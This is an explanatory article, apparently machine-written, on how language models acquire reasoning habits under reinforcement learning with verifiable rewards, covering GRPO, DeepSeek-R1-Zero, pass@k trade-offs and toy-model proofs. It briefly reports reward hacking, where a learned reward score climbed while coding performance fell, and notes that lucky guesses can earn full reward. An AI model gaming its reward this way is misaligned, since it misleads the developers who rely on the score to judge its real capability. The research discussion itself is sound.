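# Reasoning strategies that models learn from reward alone: where they come from and whether they are the best possible

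## How training on right answers works, and what would count as a best strategy

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Developers make such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Nobody shows the model how to reach an answer during this training, yet models come to check their results and to switch approaches when one isn't working. Researchers disagree about where these habits come from and how good they are.

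*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, dates the era of ever larger text-prediction training to 2018–2023 and describes a shift since then towards adding large amounts of reinforcement learning. The results are strong but poorly understood. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), John Pavlus contrasted reasoning models' gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad with a critique by Apple researchers, who reported that the accuracy of such models collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions.

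### From predicting text to rewarding answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities are called the model's policy, and all training works by changing them.

Developers first train the network to predict text. They run trillions of tokens from web pages and books through it and adjust it so that each actual next token becomes more probable. The result is called a base model. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that this objective gives every token the same weight, whatever its quality. A base model therefore learns from bad solutions as well as good ones. It is also trained to continue text rather than answer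 questions, so it may well follow a question with another question.

A simple instruction such as "think step by step" is often enough to make a model write out some intermediate working, called the trace or chain of thought. Each token of the trace becomes part of the text that later tokens depend on, so the model can use results it wrote down earlier.

One way to get better traces is imitation training, also called supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect questions with worked solutions and train the model to assign a higher probability to every token in those solutions, again with equal weight. If another model wrote the solutions, this is called distillation. Either way, the model learns to imitate the steps its demonstrator wrote down and doesn't learn any that the demonstrator left out.

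In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own traces instead of learning from a demonstrator's. A program gives each trace an outcome reward, a score that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the answer with a reference answer, and for a coding problem, it runs the code against tests. A process reward instead scores each step of the trace, but the judge is usually another trained model, which makes errors of its own.

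RLVR can therefore only reinforce what the model happened to write. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that if a base model never samples a correct answer, it gets no reward signal and training cannot improve it. They gave 500 competition-style problems to base models with 1.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), allowing eight attempts per problem. Every model produced enough correct answers for training to start.

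### One update, worked through

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common procedure for turning these scores into changes in the policy. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict from an unfinished trace how the attempt will turn out. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, note that this prediction is especially hard for long traces, because a model that revises its work may later contradict what it wrote at the start. GRPO omits the second network and instead compares attempts at the same question with one another.

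For each question the model writes a group of $G$ attempts. The checker gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each attempt receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training then raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one. To keep each update small, training limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the objective, and it penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy.

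Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a question and 4 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The advantage of a correct attempt is larger when correct attempts are rarer. If only one of the 16 had been correct, its advantage would have been +3.87. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

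Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Suppose that in one of the four correct traces, the model spends a page on a hopeless substitution, then starts again and gets the answer. Each token on the hopeless page gets +1.73, the same as each token in the step where the model changed course. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, described this to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 as "sucking supervision through a straw", and called the result noise. Patel has made a related comparison between text prediction, which gives a signal on every token, and reinforcement learning, which may take tens of thousands of tokens to give one.

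Training on right answers still works because the noise partly cancels. Suppose a habit, such as substituting the answer back into the equation, appears in all 4 correct attempts and in 3 of the 12 wrong ones. If each appearance counts as one unit, the net push is $4 \times 1.73 - 3 \times 0.58 \approx +5.2$, and the habit spreads. A useless habit that appears in half of the correct attempts and half of the wrong ones gets a net push of $2 \times 1.73 - 6 \times 0.58 \approx 0$. This simplifies the real calculation, which depends on context at every token, but it illustrates that an outcome reward spreads habits that go with success and has no particular tendency to remove habits that only waste time.

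### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025, an experiment at DeepSeek made the origin of these habits an active research question. Guo and colleagues took DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, and trained it with GRPO alone. They skipped the usual imitation stage, so this training contained no human-written traces. They used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between markers and then its answer. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to following this format. The questions covered mathematics, coding, science and logic, but the team left out mathematical proofs because they are difficult to check automatically.

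In each training step, the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. The team called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, the average accuracy of a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote over several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. Both the 77.9% and the 86.7% are well above the average human competitor's score. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a standard set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%.

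The traces also grew steadily longer over the run, and more of their text looked like reflection. Three experts had listed words such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Part of the rise in these counts may be due only to the traces getting longer.

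One trace became famous. An intermediate version of the model was solving $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$ for the sum of its real solutions. It squared both sides, rearranged its way to a fourth-degree equation, and then wrote: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It went back to the original equation and began again step by step. The paper presents this as a sign of the model learning to rethink. The printed excerpt is less conclusive than its reputation, though. The restart opens with the same squaring as before, and the excerpt ends before any answer, so a reader cannot tell whether the second look helped. (Whether such moments help in general is a separate dispute.)

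A change in the token limit also complicates the story of steady growth. The team capped each attempt at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps, then doubled the cap to 65,536. Guo and colleagues report that both performance and length jumped at that step, and they attribute the jump to the change. So part of what looks like self-development followed from the engineers' decision to raise the cap, although the model did make good use of the extra tokens.

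Liu and colleagues raise another doubt about length. GRPO as they describe it divides each attempt's advantage by the number of tokens in the attempt. A wrong answer with advantage −0.58 then receives a penalty of 0.00058 per token if it runs to 1,000 tokens, and a tenth of that if it runs to 10,000. Training therefore drifts towards long wrong answers, whether or not the extra text contains any reasoning. When they removed this division and the division by the standard deviation in their own runs, wrong answers stopped getting progressively longer. It is less clear how far this applies to R1-Zero, because the objective printed in the DeepSeek paper contains no division by length. It is safest to treat growing length alone as weak evidence of better reasoning.

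Why leave out human traces in the first place? The team's hypothesis was that human-defined reasoning patterns may limit what a model explores. Written solutions, they argue, tend to omit reflection and verification: a textbook prints the proof and leaves out the three failed attempts. A model that imitates such solutions learns to write clean derivations, and its performance has a ceiling at whatever its human examples can do. Freed from them, it might find better ways of working, including ways that no human uses. (DeepSeek did add human-style traces, and a reward for keeping to one language, when it built the more readable DeepSeek-R1.)

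R1-Zero's rising scores are compatible with this hypothesis but do not test it, and the paper's appendix gives some support to a more modest one, in which the model does not invent new ways to think. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, a significant volume of reasoning traces. Some of the web pages in its training text contained answers written by OpenAI's models. According to the appendix, the base model can already produce plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning picks out and strengthens the good ones.

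### What "best" could mean

The hypothesis speaks of better reasoning, and a strategy can be better in several respects that pull against each other.

The most obvious standard is being right in a single attempt, which researchers call pass@1. DeepSeek reported it for R1-Zero, averaging over 64 attempts per AIME problem to reduce the effect of luck. It matters to a user who sees only one answer. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) lists practical reasons why systems often have to do well on pass@1, including limits on delay and cost and the lack of a reliable checker for many questions.

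Another standard is coverage, meaning how many problems the model can solve at all, given many attempts. Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, measures coverage when $k$ is large. If a model solves a given problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1 - (1-p)^k$, and pass@k is the average of this probability over the problems.

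Suppose two models take a test with one easy problem and one hard problem. Model A solves the easy problem 90% of the time and never solves the hard one. Model B solves the easy problem 40% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time.

| Attempts (k) | Model A, pass@k | Model B, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 49.5% | 41.5% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 52.8% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 82.3% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 100.0% |

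Model A does nearly twice as well as Model B when each gets one attempt, but worse when each gets three or more. If A is what B became after training, then training made the model more reliable but left it unable to solve the hard problem.

In practice $p$ is unknown, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gave the now-standard way to estimate pass@k. The estimate uses $n$ attempts, at least as many as $k$, of which $c$ are correct. It equals $1 - \binom{n-c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$, which is one minus the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ all fail. For the 16 attempts with 4 successes above, the estimate of pass@4 is $1 - 495/1820 \approx 73\%$. Plugging the observed success rate of 25% into the simpler formula gives a biased estimate, in this case 68%.

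Their paper also gave an early demonstration that the two standards call for different behaviour. Their code-writing model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. For a version with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when the model has a hundred of them but makes a single attempt less likely to be correct.

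Training can similarly trade one standard for the other. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's majority-vote accuracy but not its pass@k. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, offers the rule of thumb that a method has sharpened the model if it raises pass@1 and lowers pass@64. Sharpening means raising the probability of solutions that the base model could already produce. Its opposite is discovery, in which the model acquires a strategy or solution that the base model practically never produced.

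*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) argues that the trade-off is unavoidable under certain conditions. It models a policy as a mixture of strategies, each with a weight and some chance of solving each problem. The weights sum to one, so giving one strategy more weight means giving others less. If each strategy is the only one that can solve some of the problems, any change in the weights that raises pass@1 lowers the chance of success on at least one problem. This need not happen if each strategy is only the best one for some problems, because moving weight to a strategy that does well on all of them may make up for the loss. And if one strategy is at least as good as every other on every problem, giving it more weight doesn't lower the chance of success on any of them.

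The theorem depends on a simplified picture of the model. A base model surely puts some weight on strategies that solve nothing, and moving weight away from those loses nothing. More importantly, the theorem fixes the list of strategies from the outset, which rules out the discovery of new ones by assumption. Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot expand the range of problems a model can solve, but the theorem shows only that reweighting a fixed set of specialised strategies involves a trade-off.

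Conversely, Barakat and colleagues proved that training directly for pass@k can lower pass@1. They explain that such training multiplies each problem's contribution to the update by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt. With $k = 10$, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time gets a weight of about 9.1, and one that it solves half the time gets about 0.02, so the hardest problems dominate the update. Because all problems share the same network, changes that help with the hardest problems can worsen performance on the rest. They illustrated this effect with experiments on mathematics and coding tasks.

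A strategy can also be best because it reaches the right answer with the least computation. R1-Zero's reward contained no term for length, so a correct answer after 500 tokens received the same reward as one after 30,000. Guo and colleagues concede that the later DeepSeek-R1 still overthinks simple questions. *GRPO-VPS* (2026), a variant of GRPO that adds feedback on intermediate steps, raised accuracy in mathematics while cutting average output length by 35.9% on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 34.0% on a 7-billion-parameter one. This suggests that outcome-only training had left in a good deal of text that the answers did not need.

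All of these standards assume the checker is right, so a strategy that is best by the checker may not be best for the real task. DeepSeek saw this during later training, when it used a learned model to score the helpfulness of answers. The score kept climbing while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. This is called reward hacking, and the team used only fixed rules for R1-Zero because they feared it. Fixed rules are harder to fool, but they still give full reward to a right answer that comes from faulty reasoning or a lucky guess. Guessing was possible on the science questions in DeepSeek's training set, which were multiple-choice with four to eight options. Guessing distorts coverage even more than it distorts training, because blind guessing on a four-option question reaches a pass@16 of 99%.

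### Two separate questions

When a strategy appears under outcome rewards, we can ask whether training created it or made common something the base model already did occasionally. We can also ask how close it comes to the best available strategy, by whichever standard we use.

Whether a strategy is new and whether it is the best possible are separate questions. A base model may have learned the perfect method for some task from a textbook but used it in only one of fifty attempts. If training raises that to fifty in fifty, the model ends up with the best possible strategy even though training discovered nothing. A new strategy can also be a poor one. GRPO compares an attempt only with other attempts at the same problem, so a clumsy search that nobody taught the model still gets an advantage of +1.73 if most of the others failed. Nor does a strategy's quality show where it came from, since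 a wasteful habit could be new or could come from the human writing the model was trained on.

The two questions also need different evidence. To find where a strategy came from, researchers have to examine what the base model could already do and what it had read. Liu and colleagues did part of this for R1-Zero by running DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 mathematics problems. They found self-reflection in its traces, including "Aha" and "wait", before any reinforcement learning. But that model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, too many for anyone to read in search of a habit's source. To judge whether a strategy is the best possible, researchers need a standard from outside the model. If a game is small enough, a computer can calculate perfect play and compare the model's moves with it. Nobody knows the best possible strategy for competition mathematics, so researchers can only compare the model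 with other models and human solvers, or count the tokens it uses.

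## What mathematical proofs say about why strategies appear

If a model is simple enough, researchers can prove what training on right answers will turn it into. The simplest result of this kind concerns the penalty that GRPO imposes when the model moves away from a reference copy. Treat each complete trace $y$ as one option, which the base model writes with probability $\pi_0(y)$ and which earns the reward $R(y)$. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

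$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over traces from the new policy. It is zero for an unchanged model and grows as the model shifts probability to traces that the base model rarely wrote. A larger $\beta$ penalizes these shifts more heavily.

### The best policy under a penalty for change

This problem has an exact solution:

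$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z} \, \pi_0(y) \, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. The quantity to be maximized equals $-\beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$. The term with $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero only if $\pi = \pi^*$, so every other policy does worse. In the words of *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), this kind of training "preserves the base policy while exponentially tilting it by the reward".

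Suppose a base model solves a problem by strategy A in 1% of attempts and by strategy B in 4%, and gets it wrong in the other 95%. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta$ is 0.2. The formula multiplies the probability of each correct strategy by $e^5 \approx 148$ and leaves the probability of a wrong answer unchanged, which gives weights of 1.48, 5.94 and 0.95. Dividing by their total gives 18% for A, 71% for B and 11% for wrong answers.

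The ratio of A to B is still 1 to 4, as it was at the start, because both strategies earn the same reward. It would be the same even if A were shorter, easier to follow and more likely to work on harder problems. A length penalty would change this. If B's longer traces earned 0.8 instead of 1, A would rise to 32% and B would fall to 47%. At $\beta = 0.05$, the same gap of 0.2 would multiply A's odds against B by about 55, and A would dominate. So the formula favours better strategies only if the reward measures what makes them better.

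Many training runs use a tiny KL penalty or none. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward itself pushes a model towards a few outcomes, and that the KL penalty only opposes this push. A small calculation with A and B illustrates this. If A, B and the wrong answers have one adjustable score each, and training follows the exact gradient of the average reward without a penalty, each score changes at a rate equal to the option's probability times the difference between its reward and the mean reward. At the start, B's score rises four times as fast as A's, only because the model writes B four times as often.

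| | Base model | Best policy with penalty ($\beta = 0.2$) | Training without penalty, at 97% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 1% | 18% | 1.3% |
| Strategy B | 4% | 71% | 96% |
| Wrong answers | 95% | 11% | 2.8% |

Without the penalty, the ratio has gone from 1:4 to about 1:76. B's lead grew only because it started ahead. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the speed in this example, but not the path. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, includes such rich-get-richer dynamics among the effects of a model's starting point. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) extends the argument to whole strategies in RLVR and proves that comparing rewards within a group can lead to a concentrated state.

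*The Path Not Taken* (2025) proves that, even without an explicit penalty, a sufficiently small update on the model's own attempts keeps the policy close to what it was before that update. But this limit is relative to the current model, not the base model, so after thousands of updates the model may have moved a long way.

### Strategies that training never samples

The formula allows almost any discovery. It multiplies the base model's probabilities, so only a trace with probability zero would stay at zero. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model gives some positive probability to every token, and so to every finite trace that its software allows it to write. With $\beta = 0.01$, the formula multiplies the probability of a correct trace by $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. The best policy would then nearly always write a correct solution even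 if the base model wrote one only once in $10^{30}$ attempts.

Sampling limits discovery. Even if DeepSeek-R1-Zero had used all 5.3 million of its training attempts on one problem, a solution with a probability of one in a billion would have had only a 0.5% chance of appearing. Until a solution appears, its probability can rise only as a side effect of what the model learns from other attempts.

A strategy can also become too rare during training for the model to relearn it. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a loop in which a valid alternative becomes rarer, so the model samples it less often, and training loses the signal that could have made it common again. In the example above, A stays at about 1% while B becomes dominant. A group of 16 attempts then contains no example of A 81% of the time, and if A drops to 0.01%, nearly every group will contain none.

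Training can partly get around the limit set by sampling, because it can raise the probability of each part of a solution separately. Suppose a problem requires 20 correct choices in a row, and the base model gets each one right half of the time. It gets all 20 right in $0.5^{20}$ of attempts, or about one in a million. A group of 16 attempts has a 0.0015% chance of containing a success, so training on this problem alone would achieve almost nothing. But suppose there are also easier problems that each require only two of these choices. The model solves those 25% of the time, and 99% of groups contain at least one success. If practice on the easier problems raises the model's accuracy on each choice to 95%, it will solve the hard problem in $0.95^{20}$ of attempts, or about 36%.

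Each choice became less than twice as likely, which is sharpening. But the complete solution became about 375,000 times as likely, and the base model almost never produced it, so by the definitions used so far the model discovered it. The formula for the best policy still holds, but it describes complete traces and doesn't cover how a network shares what it learns between problems. Wu and colleagues use the term "empirical support diffusion" for the general process in which a correct solution's probability rises from negligible to observable. In the trained models they tested, however, more problems dropped out of reach than came within reach.

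The example assumes that the easier problems contain the same choices as longer ones, and that the model recognizes those choices when they appear in a longer problem. The proofs below also make the second assumption, but experiments with trained networks can test it.

### Learning to retreat from dead ends

Backtracking involves such a chain of small choices. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, studied it in a kind of maze. The path from the start leads to a fork with $W$ branches. One branch ends at the target and the others are dead ends. Each branch contains a row of $K$ "diamonds" connected by single edges. A diamond is two points joined by $L$ parallel edges.

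The model in this proof is a table that gives the probabilities of the next edge, given the edge the model just walked and the direction it was going. These probabilities don't depend on the target, so the model has to search for it, and a checker stops the model when it gets there. The base model picks among all the edges at its current point, including the one it just walked, with equal probability.

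Wei and Kim's imitation training uses only the shortest paths, which take the correct branch and go straight to the target. Because these paths contain only forward moves, training raises the probability of continuing forward to nearly 1 and doesn't change the table entries that apply when the model is walking back.

After this training, the model follows whichever branch it enters to the end. If the branch is a dead end, the model has to back out, which is hard when $L = 5$. At the far side of each diamond, five edges lead back and one leads forward, so the model keeps retreating with probability 5/6. At the near side, one edge leads further back and five lead forward, so it keeps retreating with probability only 1/6. If it turns forward at any point, its training makes it continue all the way to the dead end, and it must start the retreat again.

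In reinforcement learning, the model walks the maze itself. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the target, minus a penalty for every step. Wei and Kim write the gradient for the score of move $a$ in situation $s$ as an average over targets $x$:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \Theta_{s,a}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[ d_x(s) \, \pi(a \mid s) \, A_x(s,a) \right]$$

Here $d_x(s)$ is the expected number of times the model is in situation $s$, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it makes move $a$ there, and $A_x(s,a)$ is the number of steps that move saves compared with the average move there. The model's own walks often reach backward-facing situations, which the shortest paths never visit, because the model keeps entering wrong branches. In those situations, continuing to retreat saves steps. Wei and Kim prove that training raises the probabilities of all useful moves, backward as well as forward,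 arbitrarily close to 1.

Backward moves in the middle of a branch may at first get worse. A model facing backwards there might be retreating from a dead end, or it might have turned round by accident on the way to the target and should turn round again. As forward moves become reliable, such accidents become rare, so facing backwards almost always means that the branch was a dead end, and the gradient starts to favour retreat. Wei and Kim saw this brief decline in a simulation with $W = K = 15$ and $L = 5$, before the average search settled at 900 steps.

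The two kinds of training lead to very different search times. Wei and Kim prove that the average search takes $\Theta(WK)$ steps after reinforcement learning and $\Theta(WL^K)$ after imitation, where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". For $W = K = 3$ and $L = 5$, these expressions come to 9 and 375. The constants matter at this size. Working out the averages from Wei and Kim's definitions gives 36 steps after reinforcement learning and about 3,180 after imitation. (The recursion in their proof multiplies the time for a retreat by $(L+1)^2/L$ per diamond, or 7.2 in this case, so $L^K$ actually understates the growth on long branches.)

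The base model, which wanders at random, needs about 438 steps. Imitation training therefore made the model seven times slower, and the slowdown gets exponentially worse on longer branches. The exponential gap in the theorem comes from imitation training that taught the model to move forward without teaching it to come back. Reinforcement learning is also much better than the base model here, but that gap isn't exponential.

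Two further results narrow down the cause. If an outside program stops the model from walking the same edge twice in the same direction, the imitation-trained model needs only $\Theta(WKL)$ steps. This simple bookkeeping removes the exponential gap, leaving a factor of $L$. If the base model imitates traces from the model trained by reinforcement, including their dead ends and retreats, it also reaches $\Theta(WK)$, so imitation can teach backtracking if the examples contain it. This fits the DeepSeek team's suspicion that polished human solutions leave out something a model needs, but it doesn't suggest that only reinforcement learning can supply what is missing.

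The base model already makes each backward move with a fair probability. But with 15 diamonds, its chance of walking from a dead end to the fork without turning round is $(5/6 \times 1/6)^{15}$, or about one in seven trillion. After training, that chance is close to 1. As with the 20 choices, making many single moves more likely produced a route that the base model almost never took.

This result depends on the penalty on length, not on the reward for reaching the target. The checker lets every walk continue until it arrives, so every walk earns the same reward of 1, and only the penalty makes some walks score higher than others. Wei and Kim expect a limit on the number of steps to have the same effect, which seems plausible because a model that wanders would run out of steps and fail. They did not prove this, though, and R1-Zero's reward had no length term, although its training did cap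 responses at tens of thousands of tokens.

### Efficiency without a price on length

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a model can become efficient even if its reward depends only on the final answer. The task is to find the end of a chain. The input lists the links of two separate chains of $n$ points each, in any order, followed by a starting point on one of them. The model writes one point after another until it writes the end of either chain. It gets a reward of 1 if that is the end of the chain containing the starting point, and 0 if it is the end of the other chain.

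Suppose the chains are 4→8→2→7 and 1→6→3→5, and the starting point is 8. An efficient model writes "2, 7", but a model that writes "4, 8, 4, 8, 2, 8, 2, 7" would earn the same reward.

Ran-Milo and colleagues first showed that the task needs some written working. Assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) with a fixed number of layers can reliably name the end for chains of every length in a single step, or in any fixed number of steps. They then proved that even a one-layer transformer can earn almost full reward by following the links, and that it can earn about the same reward very inefficiently. For any given length of working, some setting of the network almost always writes more and still gets nearly every answer right. It mostly steps backwards, sometimes forwards, and almost never onto the other chain,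 so it eventually reaches the right end.

Training can teach a model to step forward along the chain if it starts from a suitable base model. The theorem assumes that the base model is somewhat more likely to step forward than backward, that it sometimes jumps to the other chain, and that a fixed share of the training problems start within a few links of the end. Under these conditions, training makes every step a forward step with probability arbitrarily close to 1, and the time this takes grows only with the square of the chain's length. The trained model also handles starting points much further from the end than those it trained on.

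The reason lies in the jumps. In the proof, the probability of finishing on the correct side is

$$S = (1-h)\,S_{\text{no jump}} + \tfrac{1}{2}h$$

where $h$ is the probability of at least one long jump, meaning a step that changes the distance to the end by two or more. After a long jump, the model is equally likely to finish on either chain. Suppose each step carries a 5% risk of such a jump. A trace of 3 steps then contains one 14% of the time and is right at most 93% of the time. A trace of 30 steps contains one 79% of the time and is right at most 61% of the time. Each extra step is another chance to go wrong, so a reward for right answers alone indirectly favours short traces.

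Ran-Milo and colleagues call this an implicit bias towards efficient reasoning. "Bias towards reliability" might be more accurate, since it leads to efficiency where wandering is risky. The pressure fades if wandering is safe, so the theorem has to assume a minimum chance of jumping. Without that assumption, training could start near a slow but accurate solution and stay there, with almost nothing pushing it away. Similarly, training may do little to discourage a language model from checking an answer a fifth time, as long as the extra checks don't introduce errors.

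The condition on easy problems is essential. If every training problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length away from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain. An untrained model that starts far from the end almost certainly makes a long jump before it gets there, so it finishes on the correct side about half of the time, or in about 8 of a group of 16 attempts. But these successes are almost unrelated to whether any particular step went forward or backward, so on average the model learns almost nothing from them. The rule that training can't reinforce what the model never samples therefore applies to strategies as well as to answers, since a model can sample many right answers without ever sampling the method that reliably produces them.

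An experiment tested this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model with about 3 billion parameters. The problems were systems of equations in which variables depend on one another, and the reward was based on the final answer and its format.

| Difficulty of the training problems | Accuracy on problems of difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| Even mix of 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Even mix of 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

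A model trained only on problems as hard as the test did much worse than one trained only on easier problems. Easy problems still helped substantially when Ran-Milo and colleagues held constant the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the amount of training. Training on very easy problems alone did not work. A model from another family, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, showed the same pattern. Ran-Milo and colleagues describe training without easy problems as failing entirely, which is a bit strong for a model that gets more than half of the answers right, but easy problems clearly help.

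The evidence for an efficiency bias in real language models is weaker. On a version of the task with a single chain of dependencies, another language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as tracing the chain back from the requested variable and then computing the values in order. This result covers only the trained model, so it can't by itself show whether training selected this method from several that the base model used or whether the model had favoured it all along. Computing values without first finding the chain also seems much harder, so the model may not have had a serious alternative.

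### Exact gradients and sampled ones

Both proofs assume that training follows the exact average gradient, as if the model made infinitely many attempts before each update. Wei and Kim also use only the sign of the gradient, so the model's behavior in a situation that comes up once in a trillion walks changes as fast as its behavior in one that comes up on every walk. A real run with 16 attempts per question would never encounter the rarer situation. Their theorem shows the direction in which reward pushes the model, but it leaves out the problem of sampling rare situations and gives little indication of how long learning would take.

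Ran-Milo and colleagues keep the size of the gradient in their analysis, which lets them prove that training without easy problems takes exponentially long. They simplify the transformer instead. It has a single layer without the usual nonlinear attention, only part of it learns, and it starts out treating all points alike. The proof that training succeeds also requires every problem to be either quite easy or quite hard. They suspect that this is an artefact of the proof technique, because in their experiments the model also learned from problems of intermediate difficulty. The main results held in other experiments, where they sampled attempts, trained the whole network and started from small random values.

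Neither proof includes a KL penalty, which would keep the model near its base version and so stop it from making every correct move with near certainty, much as the penalty left 11% of answers wrong in the example with A and B. More importantly, both base models already make the necessary moves. Wei and Kim's sometimes retreats, and the one studied by Ran-Milo and colleagues already tends to move forward. The proofs explain how training could combine such moves into a dependable method, but not how a model could acquire a move it never makes.

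### Measuring selection in larger models

Large language models are too complicated for proofs like these, but researchers can still measure which habits training favours. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. They report that it held up in tests across different models and reinforcement learning set-ups. Their main concern is misaligned traits, since developers who know which pressure spreads such a trait could address the cause, but the framework could also be used to study a habit of checking answers.

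Population genetics offers a simple version of this kind of account. Suppose a fraction $f$ of attempts show a habit, and those attempts score $g$ higher on average than the rest. In the standard replicator equation, the habit spreads at a rate proportional to $g f (1-f)$. A habit found in 1% of attempts therefore spreads about 25 times more slowly, in percentage points, than an equally useful one found in half of them, but it still takes over eventually if $g$ stays positive. Two habits with equal rewards keep their ratio under this equation, as A and B do in the calculation with the KL penalty but not in the one without it. Which result fits a real network better depends on how its parameters link one trace to another.

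*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies an equation of this type to GRPO and measures $g$ in standard deviations within a group of attempts. The behaviours it studied concerned alignment rather than reasoning. A behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning partly predicted its frequency afterwards, but training could change that frequency dramatically. Predictions that combined the starting frequency with the selective advantage were more accurate. The report also compares predicted and actual gains in reward over 318 training runs.

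In the report's equation, the average reward rises at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of rewards within a group. If answers are either right or wrong and the model succeeds with probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It is 0.5 for a problem the model solves half the time and about 0.03 for one it solves once in a thousand attempts, so progress on the harder problem starts out about 16 times slower. If every answer in a group is wrong, the standard deviation is zero, and the report accordingly describes the reward as levelling off at the pass@k ceiling.

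*Physics of RL*, a toy model of which reasoning patterns training selects, suggests that selection may depend on transfer between tasks and how quickly a pattern improves with practice, as well as on frequency and advantage. A pattern that is useful in many environments can gain from training in all of them, if what the model learns in one carries over to the others. For example, training on both algebra and physics problems might strengthen the habit of checking a result by substituting it back, while a trick for one type of integral gains only from training on that type. A pattern that improves quickly can overtake one that starts out more successful.

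These accounts explain well why strategies become more common, but a selective advantage $g$ is only a difference in average reward. If a model tends to write "wait" in the same traces in which it corrects mistakes, both habits have a positive $g$, even if the word does nothing. To find out which habit causes the success, researchers have to intervene, for instance by adding or removing one of the habits.

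### How close the learned strategies come to the best

The convergence theorems show that, on the chain task, training on outcome rewards leads a model that follows one link per step to always go forward. Such a model can't reach the end in fewer steps. This doesn't make going forward the best strategy for every network, because the proof that the task needs written steps shows only that a fixed number of them isn't enough. It leaves open whether a deeper transformer could follow several links before writing anything down.

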